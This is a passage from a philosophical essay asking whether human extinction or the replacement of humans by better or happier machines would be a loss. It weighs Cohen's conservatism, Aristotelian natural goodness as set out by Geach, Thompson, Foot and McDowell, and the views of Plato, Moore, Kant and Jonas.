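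Cohen does not suggest any such figure. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes an earlier draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. His position is clearest when the replacement would be only somewhat better. But the machines could be far more numerous than humans as well as happier, and enough of them would outweigh a bias of any fixed size or percentage. Only an absolute ban on replacement would hold however good the successors were, and Cohen doesn't defend one.

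The threshold may also depend on a thing's history. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo could carve a statue of Eve even better than his *David*, but only by destroying the *David* and reusing its rare material. They think we should be reluctant to let him. The case for letting him would be stronger if he had only just finished the Eve and wanted to destroy it to make something better still, because the Eve would have hardly any history, whereas people have admired the *David* for centuries. Humanity has a very long history, so on this view its successors would have to be much better to justify replacing it. Newly built machines would have a weaker claim against being replaced, though it would grow as they built up a history.

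It also matters whether humanity is being replaced or only changed. Cohen imagines a man who gradually replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls the scene "ghastly". But he also says that All Souls College should remain what it is, not exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues suggest that this depends on continuity in form and function, not simply on the speed of change. The college could install electricity in a week and still be the same place, but an incongruous glass tower in the main quad would compromise it however slowly the builders worked. A transition from humans to machines would therefore not escape Cohen's objection just by being slow.

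They also compare a wife who wants her husband to overcome his envy with one who leaves him for someone less envious. The first may be acting out of love for him, and only the second has replaced him. Similarly, someone who shares Cohen's conservatism can welcome medicines that make people healthier or less envious and still object to building machines with those advantages to replace people.

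## A wolf that can reason: the Aristotelian account of what is good for a kind

Comparing a bronze worth 10 with one worth 12 assumes that one scale applies to both, which is reasonable for two statues but less so for a wolf and an oak. A vet can judge whether the wolf is healthy and a forester can judge the oak, but neither could say whether the wolf is a better wolf than the oak is an oak. Philosophers who follow Aristotle think that every living thing, including a human being, is good or defective by the standard of its own kind, and they call this natural goodness.

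Anyone who wants to replace humans with better minds must then explain what "better" means. But the same account may make it hard to say why humanity's end would be a loss, since a standard for judging humans does not obviously require that any humans exist.

### Function and reproduction in Aristotle

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the human good in what human beings characteristically do. A flute player does well by playing the flute well, and an eye by seeing well. If human beings as such have a characteristic activity, or function, they too will do well by performing it well, as Plato had already argued. Aristotle says this activity cannot be nutrition and growth, which plants share, or perception, which horses and oxen share, so it must be action guided by reason. He concludes that the human good is a complete life of such activity, performed with virtue.

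The argument goes wrong if it relies on reason being unique to us. Only humans forge banknotes, but forging them well is not part of the human good. And if our function had to be unique to us, reasoning would stop being our function once machines could reason. It is fairer to read Aristotle as describing how the parts of a human life fit together. Humans eat, perceive and raise young as other animals do, but they can do all of this for reasons, and that would still be true if other things could reason too.

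In *De Anima*, Aristotle says that the most natural act of a mature, undamaged living thing is to produce another like itself, so that it may "partake in the eternal and divine" as far as its nature allows. *On the Generation of Animals* develops the same idea: an individual animal must perish, but its kind can be everlasting, which is why there are always humans, other animals and plants. "Divine" here means everlasting, not part of a god's plan, so the idea can still serve as a secular reason for thinking human extinction a loss.

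Because Aristotle thought species were everlasting, he had no reason to ask whether the end of one would be a loss. One could extend his idea to argue that extinction defeats the purpose of every earlier act of reproduction, but this would be as true of extinction in a billion years as of extinction in 2200, and no species lasts forever.

The two passages also have different implications for humans. Aristotle assigns reproduction to the nutritive soul, the part of life we share with plants, and he sets that part aside when he identifies the human good in his function argument. A person could therefore live well by the standard of the *Ethics* without leaving descendants.

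### Good knives, good stomachs and bad events

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach defends the idea of goodness of a kind by looking at how the word "good" works. If I can see that a distant object is red, and my colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, we can conclude that it is a red car. We could not learn that it is a good car by combining separate reports that it is good and that it is a car, because we have to know what it is before we can judge whether it is good. Geach concludes that a thing can only be a good or bad something, such as a good car, and never simply good or bad.

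This doesn't make "good" ambiguous or a matter of taste. Geach compares it with "the square of". We can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number has only one square. Likewise, no one description fits both a good knife and a good stomach, but someone who knows what stomachs do can say what a good one is like.

Geach thinks the word "event" is too empty to supply a standard for good and bad. Being murdered was bad for Julius Caesar as a living creature, but good for him as someone who hoped people would worship him. We can also ask whether his killers acted well or badly. But Geach says it is senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad event. If he is right, it is also senseless to ask whether the end of humanity would be a bad event. We could ask whether it was bad for somebody, or whether the last generation acted badly, but not whether the absence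 of humans afterward was bad in itself.

This is hard to accept in full. A well-made thumbscrew is a good thumbscrew, yet it makes sense to think it bad that thumbscrews exist. Geach could reply that we mean they are bad for their victims. That reply works for thumbscrews, but people who disagree about extinction disagree about whether an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone, and a point about adjectives seems too slight to settle that.

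### From watching a species to judging an individual

In *The Representation of Life*, first published in 1995, the American philosopher Michael Thompson argues that statements like "The wolf hunts in packs" are different in kind from summaries of what most members of a species do. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true, although most mayflies die long before they can breed. Adding "if nothing interferes" doesn't help, because we need to know how a species lives before we can say what counts as interference. Bobcat cubs die unless their mother nurses them, but nobody would say that her nursing interferes with their development.

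Thompson calls the subject of these statements a life form, and the whole collection of true ones its natural history. They supply a standard through the rule that if the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that it is not F. Whether an individual is in good condition therefore depends on how its kind lives. We could make a similar rule that an individual is odd if it differs from most others, but that difference has little bearing on its condition.

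In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) imagines how a biologist might reach such a verdict. An expert on jellyfish finds a strange specimen on a distant reef. It has short tentacles, a very thin bell and too many mouths. She wonders whether it is a cross jelly, a species she knows, deformed by pollution. Then she finds that the reef is full of similar animals, and so is another reef many miles away, which the same pollution could not reach. She realises that she has found a new species and calls it the umbrella jelly. After further study, she can make five kinds of judgement.

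| Kind of judgement | Example |
|---|---|
| What kind an individual belongs to | This is an umbrella jelly. |
| How the kind lives | The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles. |
| What is happening to an individual | This umbrella jelly is swimming upwards. |
| Whether an individual is sound | This umbrella jelly is defective, because it is missing a tentacle. |
| The general standard | An umbrella jelly is defective if it is missing a tentacle. |

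The first specimen turns out to be sound, apart from perhaps a few broken tentacles. It would be badly deformed if it were a cross jelly, but it belongs to a different kind. The standard does not come from averages either. Only a tiny fraction of eggs become adults, and the seas would soon be full of jellyfish if most of them did, but the expert will still write that the egg becomes a polyp and then an adult.

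An individual that departs from the description is defective only if the feature it lacks plays some part in the life of the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot, who taught Thompson, gives the example of a blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head. If the bird can feed, fly and breed as well as any other, nothing is wrong with it.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot extends this account to human character. She treats practical reason, the ability to act for reasons, as a faculty like sight. A human who can't tell by looking when a tomato is ripe has defective eyesight, though a house cat with the same limitation does not. Similarly, Foot thinks a cruel or unjust person has a defective will by the standard of human life. She acknowledges that reason greatly changes what we evaluate, since other animals pursue the good things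 they see, while humans pursue what they see as good. But she holds that evaluations of humans and other animals have the same logical structure.

### Does evolution set the standard?

Evolutionary biologists often explain a trait by its contribution to past reproduction, but reproductive success is not the same as goodness. In *Is Biology a Normative Science?*, McGinn (2020) imagines sickly organisms that outnumber healthier rivals by having more offspring, and intelligent animals that lose ground to less intelligent ones because they have fewer young in order to care for them better. If natural goodness were reproductive success, the sickly and less intelligent organisms would be better than their rivals, and machines that spread faster than humans would be better than humans, however miserable the machines were. Critch guessed that some people who work on AI would accept human extinction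 because they expect AI to be fitter to survive, which comes close to equating goodness with reproductive success.

Foot replies that her notion of function differs from the evolutionary one. Calling a feature an adaptation makes a claim about the history of the species, while giving its function describes the part it plays in the life that members lead now. Thompson agrees that natural history contains no hypotheses about the past. The frog's heart beats to circulate its blood, whatever caused frogs to have hearts. He adds that even if a divine mind had created a species to cover a river's banks in pink fur, this would not change what its organs were for or which individuals were defective.

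This answers the charge that selection sets the standard. McGinn's examples help Foot, because calling the prolific animals sickly requires a standard of health other than the number of their young. The reply is less helpful in deciding where one kind ends and another begins. Thompson accepts that the characteristics of a life form can change, but he treats identifying a species across geological ages as outside his subject. People who replaced their bodies piece by piece, as Cohen imagined, would be subject to the human standard as long as they remained human, but the account does not specify when they would stop being human.

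### The wolf's question

John McDowell, a philosopher sympathetic to Aristotle, raises a different difficulty in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). Wolves need to cooperate when they hunt, so a wolf that eats its share of the kill without helping is defective. Suppose a wolf acquires reason. Unlike an ordinary wolf, it can imagine lying in the grass while the others hunt, and ask why it should join them.

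A wolf that can reason can't infer that it needs to cooperate from the fact that wolves need to hunt in packs, just as I can't infer that I have 32 teeth from the fact that human beings do. The wolf may discover that the others will stop sharing with it if it doesn't cooperate, or that it is fond of them, but these reasons come from its own interests or affections. McDowell concludes that once an animal can reason, the nature of its species no longer has unquestioned authority over what the animal does.

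A woman can ask in the same way why she should help to continue the human species. Pointing out that humans bear and raise children only describes the practice she is questioning. Her position may be stronger than the wolf's. The pack has a complaint against the idle wolf because it takes meat that others have caught, but a woman without children need not have taken anything from anyone.

Foot answers that the standards of good reasoning are themselves relative to a species. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, human reasoning that ignored what humans need would not be rational. The wolf's question would then be fair, but a wolf that reasoned well, as a wolf, would recognise the pack's need as a reason. McDowell says instead that a good upbringing gives people a second nature, through which they recognise such reasons, and that ethics needs no foundation in facts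 about the species.

Thompson denies that Foot's approach has to base ethics on facts observed from outside. He points out that we know some things about ourselves without observation. Someone who gets up from the kitchen table to put a camera away upstairs knows what he is doing before he makes any movement that would reveal it. Thompson suggests that we might similarly know from within human life what human beings have reason to do, rather than learning it by observation, as an expert learns about jellyfish.

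If this defence succeeds, it also limits how far the account can support someone who finds extinction repugnant. Thompson accepts that we can discover which practical thoughts are sound in a human being only by using our own practical judgement. To find out whether a good human being would care whether the species continues, we therefore have to consider whether there is reason to care, and human nature can't provide independent support for the answer.

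### When everyone stays childless

In *Natural Goodness*, Foot counts the inability to reproduce as a defect in a human being, but not the choice to be childless or celibate. Human good includes more than reproduction, and the demands of someone's work may give them reason to forgo family life. Rosalind Hursthouse, another modern Aristotelian, calls the inability to have children "a lack, a privation, a misfortune". The philosopher Christine Overall quotes this remark in the MIT Press Reader's *Why Choosing to Have Children Is an Ethical Issue* to challenge the idea that having children is the default. She argues that the choice to have children needs more justification than the choice not to, because it creates a new and vulnerable human being.

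Thompson's view of natural history allows an account like Foot's to find fault with a whole generation, even if everyone in it lives the same way. On this view, a statement about a life form can be true even if hardly any individuals fit it, so it could remain true that humans bear and raise children in a generation when nobody did. If a virus made everyone infertile, every human being would have a defect, just as they would if it made everyone blind.

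A defect is harder to find if everyone chooses to be childless. Sidgwick's excuse for one person's celibacy fails when nobody is having children, but Foot's does not depend on what others do. If the demands of medicine or music can give one person reason to renounce family life, other pursuits could give everyone else a reason too.

A defender of the account could reply that a kind sometimes needs only some of its members to do something. A bee colony does well when thousands of workers leave breeding to the queen, but it dies out if no bee breeds. Similarly, there need be nothing wrong with a person who has no children, but something is wrong if nobody has any. It is unclear, though, who would be at fault. Everyone might be, for ignoring the fact that nobody else was having children, but only if a good human being would treat that fact as a reason to have some. To show that, we would first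 have to show that the continuation of humanity matters.

Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, states Foot's test more exactly: a feature or operation is good if some aspect of the organism's life depends on it. Keeping promises passes the test, because people who cannot trust one another live badly. Having children ordinarily passes too, because the old need younger people to grow food and nurse them. In the contented last generation, however, machines do this work. Its members might still need successors to complete their projects, but they may have lost this attachment, which Scheffler described. *The Natural*, Philosophy Experiments' interview with Foot, introduces her view as beginning from the objective needs of human beings. The account therefore cannot appeal to people who will never be conceived, because they have no needs.

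The account can more easily condemn choosing childlessness for a bad reason. Foot regards vices as failures to respond properly to reasons. A generation that stayed childless out of contempt for humanity might be showing a vice, while one that did so because every child would live in torment would not. Foot also does not treat survival as the supreme human good. She argues that a farm boy from the Sudetenland acted rationally when he let the Nazis execute him rather than serve in the SS. If one person can act well by accepting death, a generation could presumably act well by accepting extinction, for instance if it could survive only by forcing women to bear children.

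The infertile generation and the childless one would leave behind the same empty planet. But on the Aristotelian account, every member of the infertile generation has a defect, and perhaps no member of the childless one does, because the account applies to the people and not to the planet they leave behind.

### Why a machine is not a better human

The Aristotelian account gives a good reply to one argument for replacement. The argument is that humans are valuable because they reason, acquire knowledge and treat one another justly, and that machines will do all of this better, so they will be what we have only imperfectly managed to be. On the Aristotelian account, judging a machine as an improved human is like judging an umbrella jelly as a cross jelly. A mind with no childhood, hunger or old age would be severely abnormal by the human standard. It might be perfectly sound by the standard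 of its own kind, but that would not make it a better human.

Thompson applies this even to virtue. He says we know no more about what would count as a reason for action among Martians than about what would count as good eyesight for them. Justice as we understand it might have no place in a sufficiently alien way of life. *The Representation of Life* also allows for a rational species whose members reason only about how to get whatever they happen to want. On this account, they need not be defective, though a human being who lived like that would be.

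Many people will find this too permissive. If a machine tortured someone for amusement, the fact that machines of its kind characteristically did so would be a poor defence. Kant and his followers hold that the basic principles of morality apply to every rational being, whatever its species. If they are right, humans and machines can be judged on at least one common scale, and a machine that was more just than any human would rank higher on it. The Aristotelian could still say that the machine was not a better human, but that might not matter to someone who cared mainly about justice.

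It is also unclear whether machines would have a life form at all. Thompson thinks that facts about an artefact's purpose, such as that a carburettor is for mixing air and fuel, depend on what people have thought and intended, while a species can have a way of life that nobody has noticed. A newly built machine might therefore seem good or bad only as a tool. But Thompson also says that thought is a phenomenon of life if anything is, so a machine that really thought would apparently have a life form of its own. Its makers' intentions would then not determine what was good for it, just as a divine mind's wish for pink fur would not determine what was good for a furry animal.

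The account is less effective against the argument from happiness, which does not claim that machines would be better humans. What a creature needs to flourish may depend on its kind, since a wolf needs companions and a tiger can do without them. But we can sometimes compare how animals of different kinds are faring. A vet with a single dose of painkiller should give it to a dog in agony rather than a cat with a scratch. If we can compare joy in a similar way, machine lives could contain more of it than ours, even if there is no answer to whether a human or a machine is the better specimen. Geach could refuse to conclude that the world would be better with the machines in it, but he would then have to give up the claim that it would be worse with no one in it.

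### From good members to a good world

The theory of natural goodness can explain why lameness is a defect in a wolf, but not why it would be bad for a valley to have no wolves. We don't think the dodo's extinction shows that dodos were defective birds. An Aristotelian therefore needs a further argument to show that human extinction would be a loss.

Perhaps a kind has a good of its own, which extinction damages. A life form is a poor candidate for having such a good, because on Thompson's account it is not a large organism. He compares it with a language, which he distinguishes from the community that speaks it. Latin did not become ungrammatical when its last native speakers died. A population is a better candidate, since it can grow, weaken and die out. But to call its end a defect, we need to know how long a human population characteristically lasts, and Lenman denied that human history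 has any normal length.

Another approach is to ask what a good human being would regret. Foot describes virtues as correcting tendencies that make it hard for people to act well. Humans tend to neglect those who will live long after them, so concern for posterity could be a virtue. A person who had it might grieve to learn that there would be no posterity, and the grief would be fitting even if the absence of humans was not bad from every point of view. Intelligent machines with a sound character of their own kind might feel no such grief, and they would not be mistaken.

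This is probably the most an Aristotelian can get without adding a claim about the value of the world, but it depends on what concern for posterity involves. If we tend to neglect future people, the remedy is to stop doing things like poisoning the rivers they will drink from. That requires us to treat well whoever comes after us, but not obviously to make sure that someone comes after us.

Replacement also makes it harder to say what a good human being would regret. Thompson holds that creatures exactly like us, who had evolved separately on a planet exactly like Earth, would have a different life form from ours. Suppose they settled on Earth after the contented last generation had died, and lived just as humans had. Someone who had cared about friendship, music and family life would find nothing missing, unless they had also cared about humanity in particular. Thompson's account implies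 that one kind has replaced another, but it doesn't imply that anyone should mind.

An Aristotelian could instead claim that the world is better for containing creatures that are good of their kind. Extinction would then make the world worse by removing good human beings. But by the same principle, healthy tapeworms would be worth keeping too, and flourishing machines would count as much as flourishing humans. If there is no common scale for comparing kinds, we could not use the principle to judge whether replacing humans with machines made the world better or worse. A defender might add that a greater variety of kinds makes a world better, an idea with a long history from Plato to Aquinas. That would be a reason to want machines alongside humans rather than instead of them.

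Any such claim goes beyond an account of what makes a good wolf or a good human being. It calls the existence of these creatures good without reference to what that existence is good for or a good example of. Geach rejected this use of the word. Plato thought that goodness of this kind exists and does not depend on anyone being there to benefit from it.

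## A beautiful world with no one in it: Plato, Moore and Jonas

Rain is good for a farmer. If there were no farmers, nobody would miss the rain, and on the person-affecting view there would be nothing bad about that. Plato and the philosophers who followed him believed that some things are simply good, whether or not they are good for anyone. If they are right, a world can be worse for lacking something good even though nobody in it is worse off.

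A Platonist thinks that a just city or a starry sky can make the world better without benefiting anybody, and that this would be true even if nobody believed it. This goes further than saying that such things have final value, that is, that they are valuable for their own sake. Pleasure has final value, but it is also good for the person who feels it.

### The pruning knife and the sun

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a thing's function is what only it can do or what it does best. Only eyes can see. A dagger can cut a vine shoot, but a pruning knife cuts it better. A thing's excellence is whatever lets it perform its function well, such as sharpness in a knife. Socrates thinks the soul's function includes deliberating, ruling and living, and that its excellence is justice, so he concludes that a just person lives well.

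Like the theory of natural goodness, Plato's account explains what makes a pruning knife good but not why there should be any. It also offers humans little security, because a function can belong to whatever performs it best. If machines came to deliberate better than any human being, deliberation would no longer be the function of our minds, just as pruning is not the function of a dagger, which can cut vines but does it less well than a pruning knife.

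In the sixth book of the *Republic*, Socrates compares the Form of the Good to the sun. The sun makes things visible and makes them grow, and the Good likewise makes things knowable and is the source of their being. Just actions are beneficial because of their relation to the Good. For Plato, a Form is a single perfect thing in which many imperfect things share. The circles in a child's exercise book are all a little crooked, but they are circles because they come close to what a circle is. Similarly, a fair judge and a loyal friend are good because they share for a while in the Good.

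Plato's idea of the Good doesn't by itself make human extinction a loss. He says in the *Symposium* that beautiful things come into being and perish without making Beauty itself any greater or smaller. If the same is true of the Good, the end of humanity would not diminish it, just as wiping a blackboard doesn't change geometry. Only the people and human works that shared in the Good would disappear. To call that a loss, a Platonist has to add that it is better for such things to exist than for the Good to exist alone.

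### A full world, with and without its maker

Plato comes close to adding this in the *Timaeus* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1929). A divine craftsman, the demiurge, builds the world on an eternal model. He is good and without envy, so he wants everything to be as good as possible. After making the stars and the other gods, he tells the gods that three mortal kinds are still missing. Without these, he says, "the Heaven will be imperfect" ("incomplete" in Benjamin Jowett's translation), because the world must contain every kind of living creature.

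The demiurge adds that if he made these creatures himself, they would be equal to the gods. He wants them to be mortal, so he leaves the work to the lesser gods. This is surprising for a perfectionist, since he could have made more gods instead, but he thinks the world also needs something inferior to them. A Platonist who follows him can say that better minds would not make up for the absence of human ones.

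The passage gives less reason to value human beings in particular. According to Bury's note, the three mortal kinds are the inhabitants of air, water and earth, so if humans died out, the earth would still have inhabitants such as wolves and elephants. Humans have a larger part in the rest of the story, because a person who persists in living badly is reborn as an animal, but a secular argument can hardly rely on reincarnation.

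In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy called Plato's idea the principle of plenitude and traced its influence from the *Timaeus* through Plotinus and the medieval theologians to Leibniz and the eighteenth century. He argued that Plato had joined two different ideas of perfection. The Good of the *Republic* is complete and needs nothing, but the maker in the *Timaeus* is so good that he must give existence to other things. Later writers concluded that a perfect source must produce everything that could exist, and that the world is better the more kinds of things it contains.

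The claim that everything possible exists is hard to believe without a craftsman. In *Value and Existence* (1979), the philosopher John Leslie suggests that the world may exist because it is good that it exists, without needing anyone to create it. But anyone who gives this explanation has to say why so many good things, such as the dodo, are missing. An atheist can still accept that a fuller world is better, because that claim is about what makes a world good, not how it came about.

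If every kind counts equally, however, the extinction of humanity is no worse than the extinction of one beetle species among hundreds of thousands, and a new strain of smallpox makes the world better. Variety more plausibly matters among things that are worth having. Leibniz writes in his *Theodicy* (1710) that it would be foolish to fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. Even if Virgil is the best poet, a first copy of Ovid adds more to the library than another copy of the *Aeneid*.

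Leibniz's example explains why one might want to keep humans in a universe that already had many machine civilisations. It is less helpful if ours is the only civilisation and one kind of machine replaces it, because the library has one book both before and after the exchange. If the machines developed into a thousand different kinds of mind, the library would grow, and someone who values variety and could not keep both humans and machines might have to choose the machines.

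### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore defended the idea that something can be good without being good for anyone, and he did so without relying on an account of how the world began. In the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he quotes a long passage by Henry Sidgwick and argues against it.

Sidgwick claims that no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. He thinks beauty is more than a matter of taste, but says that people who call it objective usually mean that there is a standard valid for all minds, not that beauty exists independently of any mind. He also accepts that an artist may work without thinking of the people who will see the result, and that a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who possesses it. But he thinks most people will agree, on reflection,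 that beauty and knowledge are worth pursuing only if they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human existence.

Moore replies that he does consider it rational to produce beauty that nobody will see. He asks us to imagine a world with everything we most admire, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, all in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we ought to produce it rather than the ugly one if we could.

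Moore admits that we will probably never face such a choice, and that in any real choice, effects on conscious beings matter more than beauty alone. He also grants that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But he needs only one case, however extreme, in which beauty counts for something by itself. If there is one, beauty is part of what makes a world good and not just a means to somebody's enjoyment.

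The example is less decisive than Moore hoped. We have to picture the two worlds to imagine them, which makes us spectators. Our preference may also depend too much on the filth, which is disgusting only to creatures with bodies like ours. If the choice were between a red canyon and a flat grey plain, both on a planet that nobody will ever reach, some people would still prefer the canyon, but others would have no preference.

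Moore's account of beauty adds to the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he defined a beautiful thing as one that it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. On this definition, calling the unseen canyon beautiful means that looking at it would be good. But a delicious meal does no good if nobody eats it, and one can wonder why a view worth seeing would do any good if nobody sees it.

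A 1973 case from the philosopher Richard Routley may support Moore's claim better. The last man on Earth spends his remaining days destroying every living thing he can, painlessly if we like. Most people think he acts badly, though no human will suffer from what he does. Animals have interests too, so to test the claim we should suppose that he only fells ancient forests where no animals live. If that still seems wrong, perhaps unseen beauty matters, though we may just be objecting to his character.

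Even if Moore is right, it doesn't follow that the end of humanity would be a loss. After the contented last generation has died, cathedrals will crumble, but the mountains and sunsets will still be there, the rivers will be cleaner, and forests will grow over motorways. If unseen beauty were all that mattered, our disappearance might be an improvement. Moore's comparison of two worlds gives the last people a reason to leave the planet green rather than poisoned, but no reason to have children.

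### Moore changes his mind

Moore never thought unseen beauty had much value. In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he says that a beautiful object has comparatively little value if no one is conscious of it. In the sixth, he concedes to Sidgwick that the mere existence of beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 1912, in *Ethics*, Moore held that everything intrinsically good involves some state of consciousness.

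Moore said so plainly thirty years later, in his reply to his critics in *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), edited by Paul Arthur Schilpp. He no longer believed what he had written in *Principia*, and thought that nothing could be good unless somebody was having some experience. On this view, a beautiful world with no one in it contains nothing good.

But Moore kept the Platonic part of his view. His critic H. J. Paton had argued that goodness depends on a rational will. Moore replied that even if nothing at all had existed, it would still have been true that certain states of affairs would be good, just as it would have been true that a scarlet thing would be red. On this view, facts about what would be good don't depend on a mind, even though good things do.

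This later view explains how extinction could be a loss even though nobody is left to judge it. Suppose that friendship is good. It would still be good after the last person dies, but there would be none. The empty planet would therefore be worse than it might have been, whatever anyone thinks of it. An opponent like Narveson will answer that friendship is good for friends, so its absence is no loss when nobody is there to miss out on it. Moore can't prove otherwise, since he thought that judgements about what is good in itself do not rest on other judgements.

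### What a spectator adds

Moore thinks that a beautiful world with people enjoying it is much better than an empty one, and that the difference is greater than the value of the enjoyment by itself. His principle of organic unities says that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In his view, an unseen landscape has little or no value, and being conscious of a blank wall may have little value too, but being conscious of a beautiful landscape is very good.

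The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this as a formula. If admiring contemplation has value *a* by itself, the existence of the beautiful thing has value *b*, and their combination has a further value *c*, the value of the whole is

*a* + *b* + *c*.

Moore gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the principle works.

| World | *a* | *b* | *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful, with nobody in it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
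| People admiring beauty that they only imagine | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| People admiring beauty that is really there | 10 | 1 | 50 | 61 |

When the contented last generation dies, the world's value falls from 61 to 1. The remaining 1 is the value of the mountains' beauty, which hasn't changed. If unseen beauty is worth nothing, as Moore later thought, the total falls from 60 to 0, so the loss is the same. His doubts about the two worlds therefore shouldn't change how bad he thinks extinction is.

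Most of the loss in this example depends on *c*, but a critic may doubt that *c* exists and say that all the value lies in the enjoyment. Moore answers by imagining a man who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company that are unreal, and who never finds out. Moore thinks a universe containing only this man would be much worse than one in which the scenery and the company existed, partly because the man's beliefs are false. Joshua Shepherd reads Moore as holding that such experiences have little value on their own and matter as parts of a highly valuable whole. People who care only about how life feels from the inside will see no loss in the illusion.

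Moore's other great good is personal affection, which he understands mainly as admiration for someone's good states of mind. If Anna enjoys a sunset, it is good that Ben admires her enjoyment, and also good that Clara admires Ben's admiration. A single survivor on a beautiful island could enjoy the sunset but would have no one to admire or be admired by. The extinction of a society therefore destroys this admiration between people as well as their private pleasures.

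Moore also thought that the more of these goods there are, the better. His view resembles the total view in that respect, but he would measure the future differently. He thought pleasure by itself was a very minor good and pain a very great evil. Losing a long future of dull contentment would therefore not matter much, and a future with a great deal of agony might be worse than a beautiful planet with no one on it.

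### Kant's desert

In section 86 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant says that without human beings the whole of creation would be a mere desert, in vain and without a final purpose. He explicitly rejects the idea that we exist to look at the world, though his claim sounds like Moore's. If the world had no purpose, he argues, being observed would not give it one. Our happiness does not give it one either, because wanting to be happy does not explain why we should exist. He thinks that only a good will can give the world a purpose, meaning the worth that people give themselves by acting freely and rightly.

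Moore would find both great goods and great evils on a planet of connoisseurs who have perfect taste in music and landscape but are cruel to their servants. Kant would still call the planet a desert if nobody on it ever acted from a good will. If Kant is right, extinction is a loss because it would end honesty and kindness. The absence of anyone to admire the Alps would not matter in itself.

Kant's word "desert" overlooks the other animals. A planet on which otters play and wolves care for their cubs has something good in it, unless only moral agents can have lives worth living. It is also unclear how such a planet could be "in vain", as an undelivered letter is, if nobody made it for a purpose. Kant goes on to argue from our moral purpose to a moral author of the world. Without that author, a secular reader can keep at most the claim that moral goodness has a special worth and would be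 missing from such a planet.

### Jonas's first commandment

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, tried to turn a thought like Kant's into a duty. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he observes that earlier moral philosophers took it for granted that there would always be people. Technology now lets us decide whether there will be. Jonas acknowledges that religious faith could give us a reason for humanity to continue, but people can't acquire faith at will, so he looks for a reason that doesn't depend on it.

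1. It is better for there to be beings with purposes than for there to be none.
2. Living things have purposes, the most basic of which is to stay alive.
3. Human beings, alone among the living things we know, can take responsibility for others and for what they do.
4. This capacity is itself a good, and those who have it are responsible for making sure that it does not disappear from the world.

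Jonas concludes that we must act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He calls human beings "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". If they disappeared, no one would be left who could have duties.

Jonas says we owe humanity's survival to the idea of man, which requires that there be human beings to embody it. He doesn't think we owe it to people who will never be born, because they have no rights. His view is close to Plato's, though Plato's Forms don't need anyone to look after them. On Jonas's view, the last generation would be wrong to let humanity end even if everyone consented. He allows that an individual may have a right to commit suicide, but denies that humanity has one. Contractualists like Finneron-Burns think nobody could complain if a contented generation chose to have no children, but Jonas would say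 that generation had betrayed the idea of man.

Jonas takes it as self-evident that a world with purposes is better than one without. But tapeworms have purposes too, and a wolf that could reason, as in McDowell's example, could ask why it should share the aims of living things in general.

Jonas's most memorable example is a newborn baby. He thinks its mere breathing obliges the people around it to care for it, and that anyone who looks at the baby can see this without argument. This is persuasive for a baby who already exists. But its helplessness only gives us a reason to feed it, and doesn't show that there must always be babies, or people to feed them.

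Jonas also needs to show why having a good capacity would create a duty to perpetuate it. People who can play the viola da gamba may hope that others will learn, but few would say they have a duty to ensure that someone always can. Jonas might reply that responsibility is special, because without it there would be no duties of any kind. That is true, but nobody would be neglecting a duty either, so the absence of responsibility need not be a misfortune, just as a place where nothing can burn is no worse off without a fire brigade.

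The reply to this depends on what humans would leave behind. If animals would still be in pain, with nobody able to help them, then there would still be a need for beings capable of responsibility. Someone who thinks humans do animals more harm than good will draw the opposite conclusion. Jonas himself thinks this capacity is worth having in the world even apart from the good it does, and here he relies on the same kind of intuition as Moore.

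### If the spectators were machines

Suppose conscious machines replace us and notice far more in a landscape than we do. On the table's scale, their admiration would be worth 20 instead of 10, and its combination with real beauty would be worth 100 instead of 50. The world would then be worth 121, almost twice as much as before. Moore speaks of the pleasures of "human intercourse", but his principle doesn't depend on the species of the friends, so if machines can love one another and enjoy the sunset, they can give the world whatever value we gave it.

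For Moore, however, it would matter how the machines lived. He ranks admiring beauty that one correctly believes to be real above admiring beauty that one knows to be imaginary, and puts mistaken admiration lowest. Machines that spent their lives in simulated gardens, knowing the gardens were simulated, would get the 20 but not the 100, so on these figures a human being admiring a real hillside does better. Machines that mistook the gardens for real ones would do worse still.

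Sidgwick offers no firmer defence of humanity. He says that the only alternative to happiness as an ultimate end is the excellence of *human* existence, but his reasons for restricting it to humans are practical. He thinks nobody seriously proposes to perfect the lower animals for their own sake. He also says that our influence on intelligences other than humans and God cannot "at present" be a matter of scientific discussion. That subject is harder to dismiss for people who are building such intelligences.

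Kant's remark is not specific to our species either. He says that creation would be pointless without human beings, but adds in brackets that he means rational beings in general. An honest machine would therefore keep creation from being pointless as well as an honest person would. However, in the *Groundwork* he says that whatever has a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while a person has a dignity that has no equivalent. This principle forbids killing people to make room for better machines, but it does not require anyone to have children.

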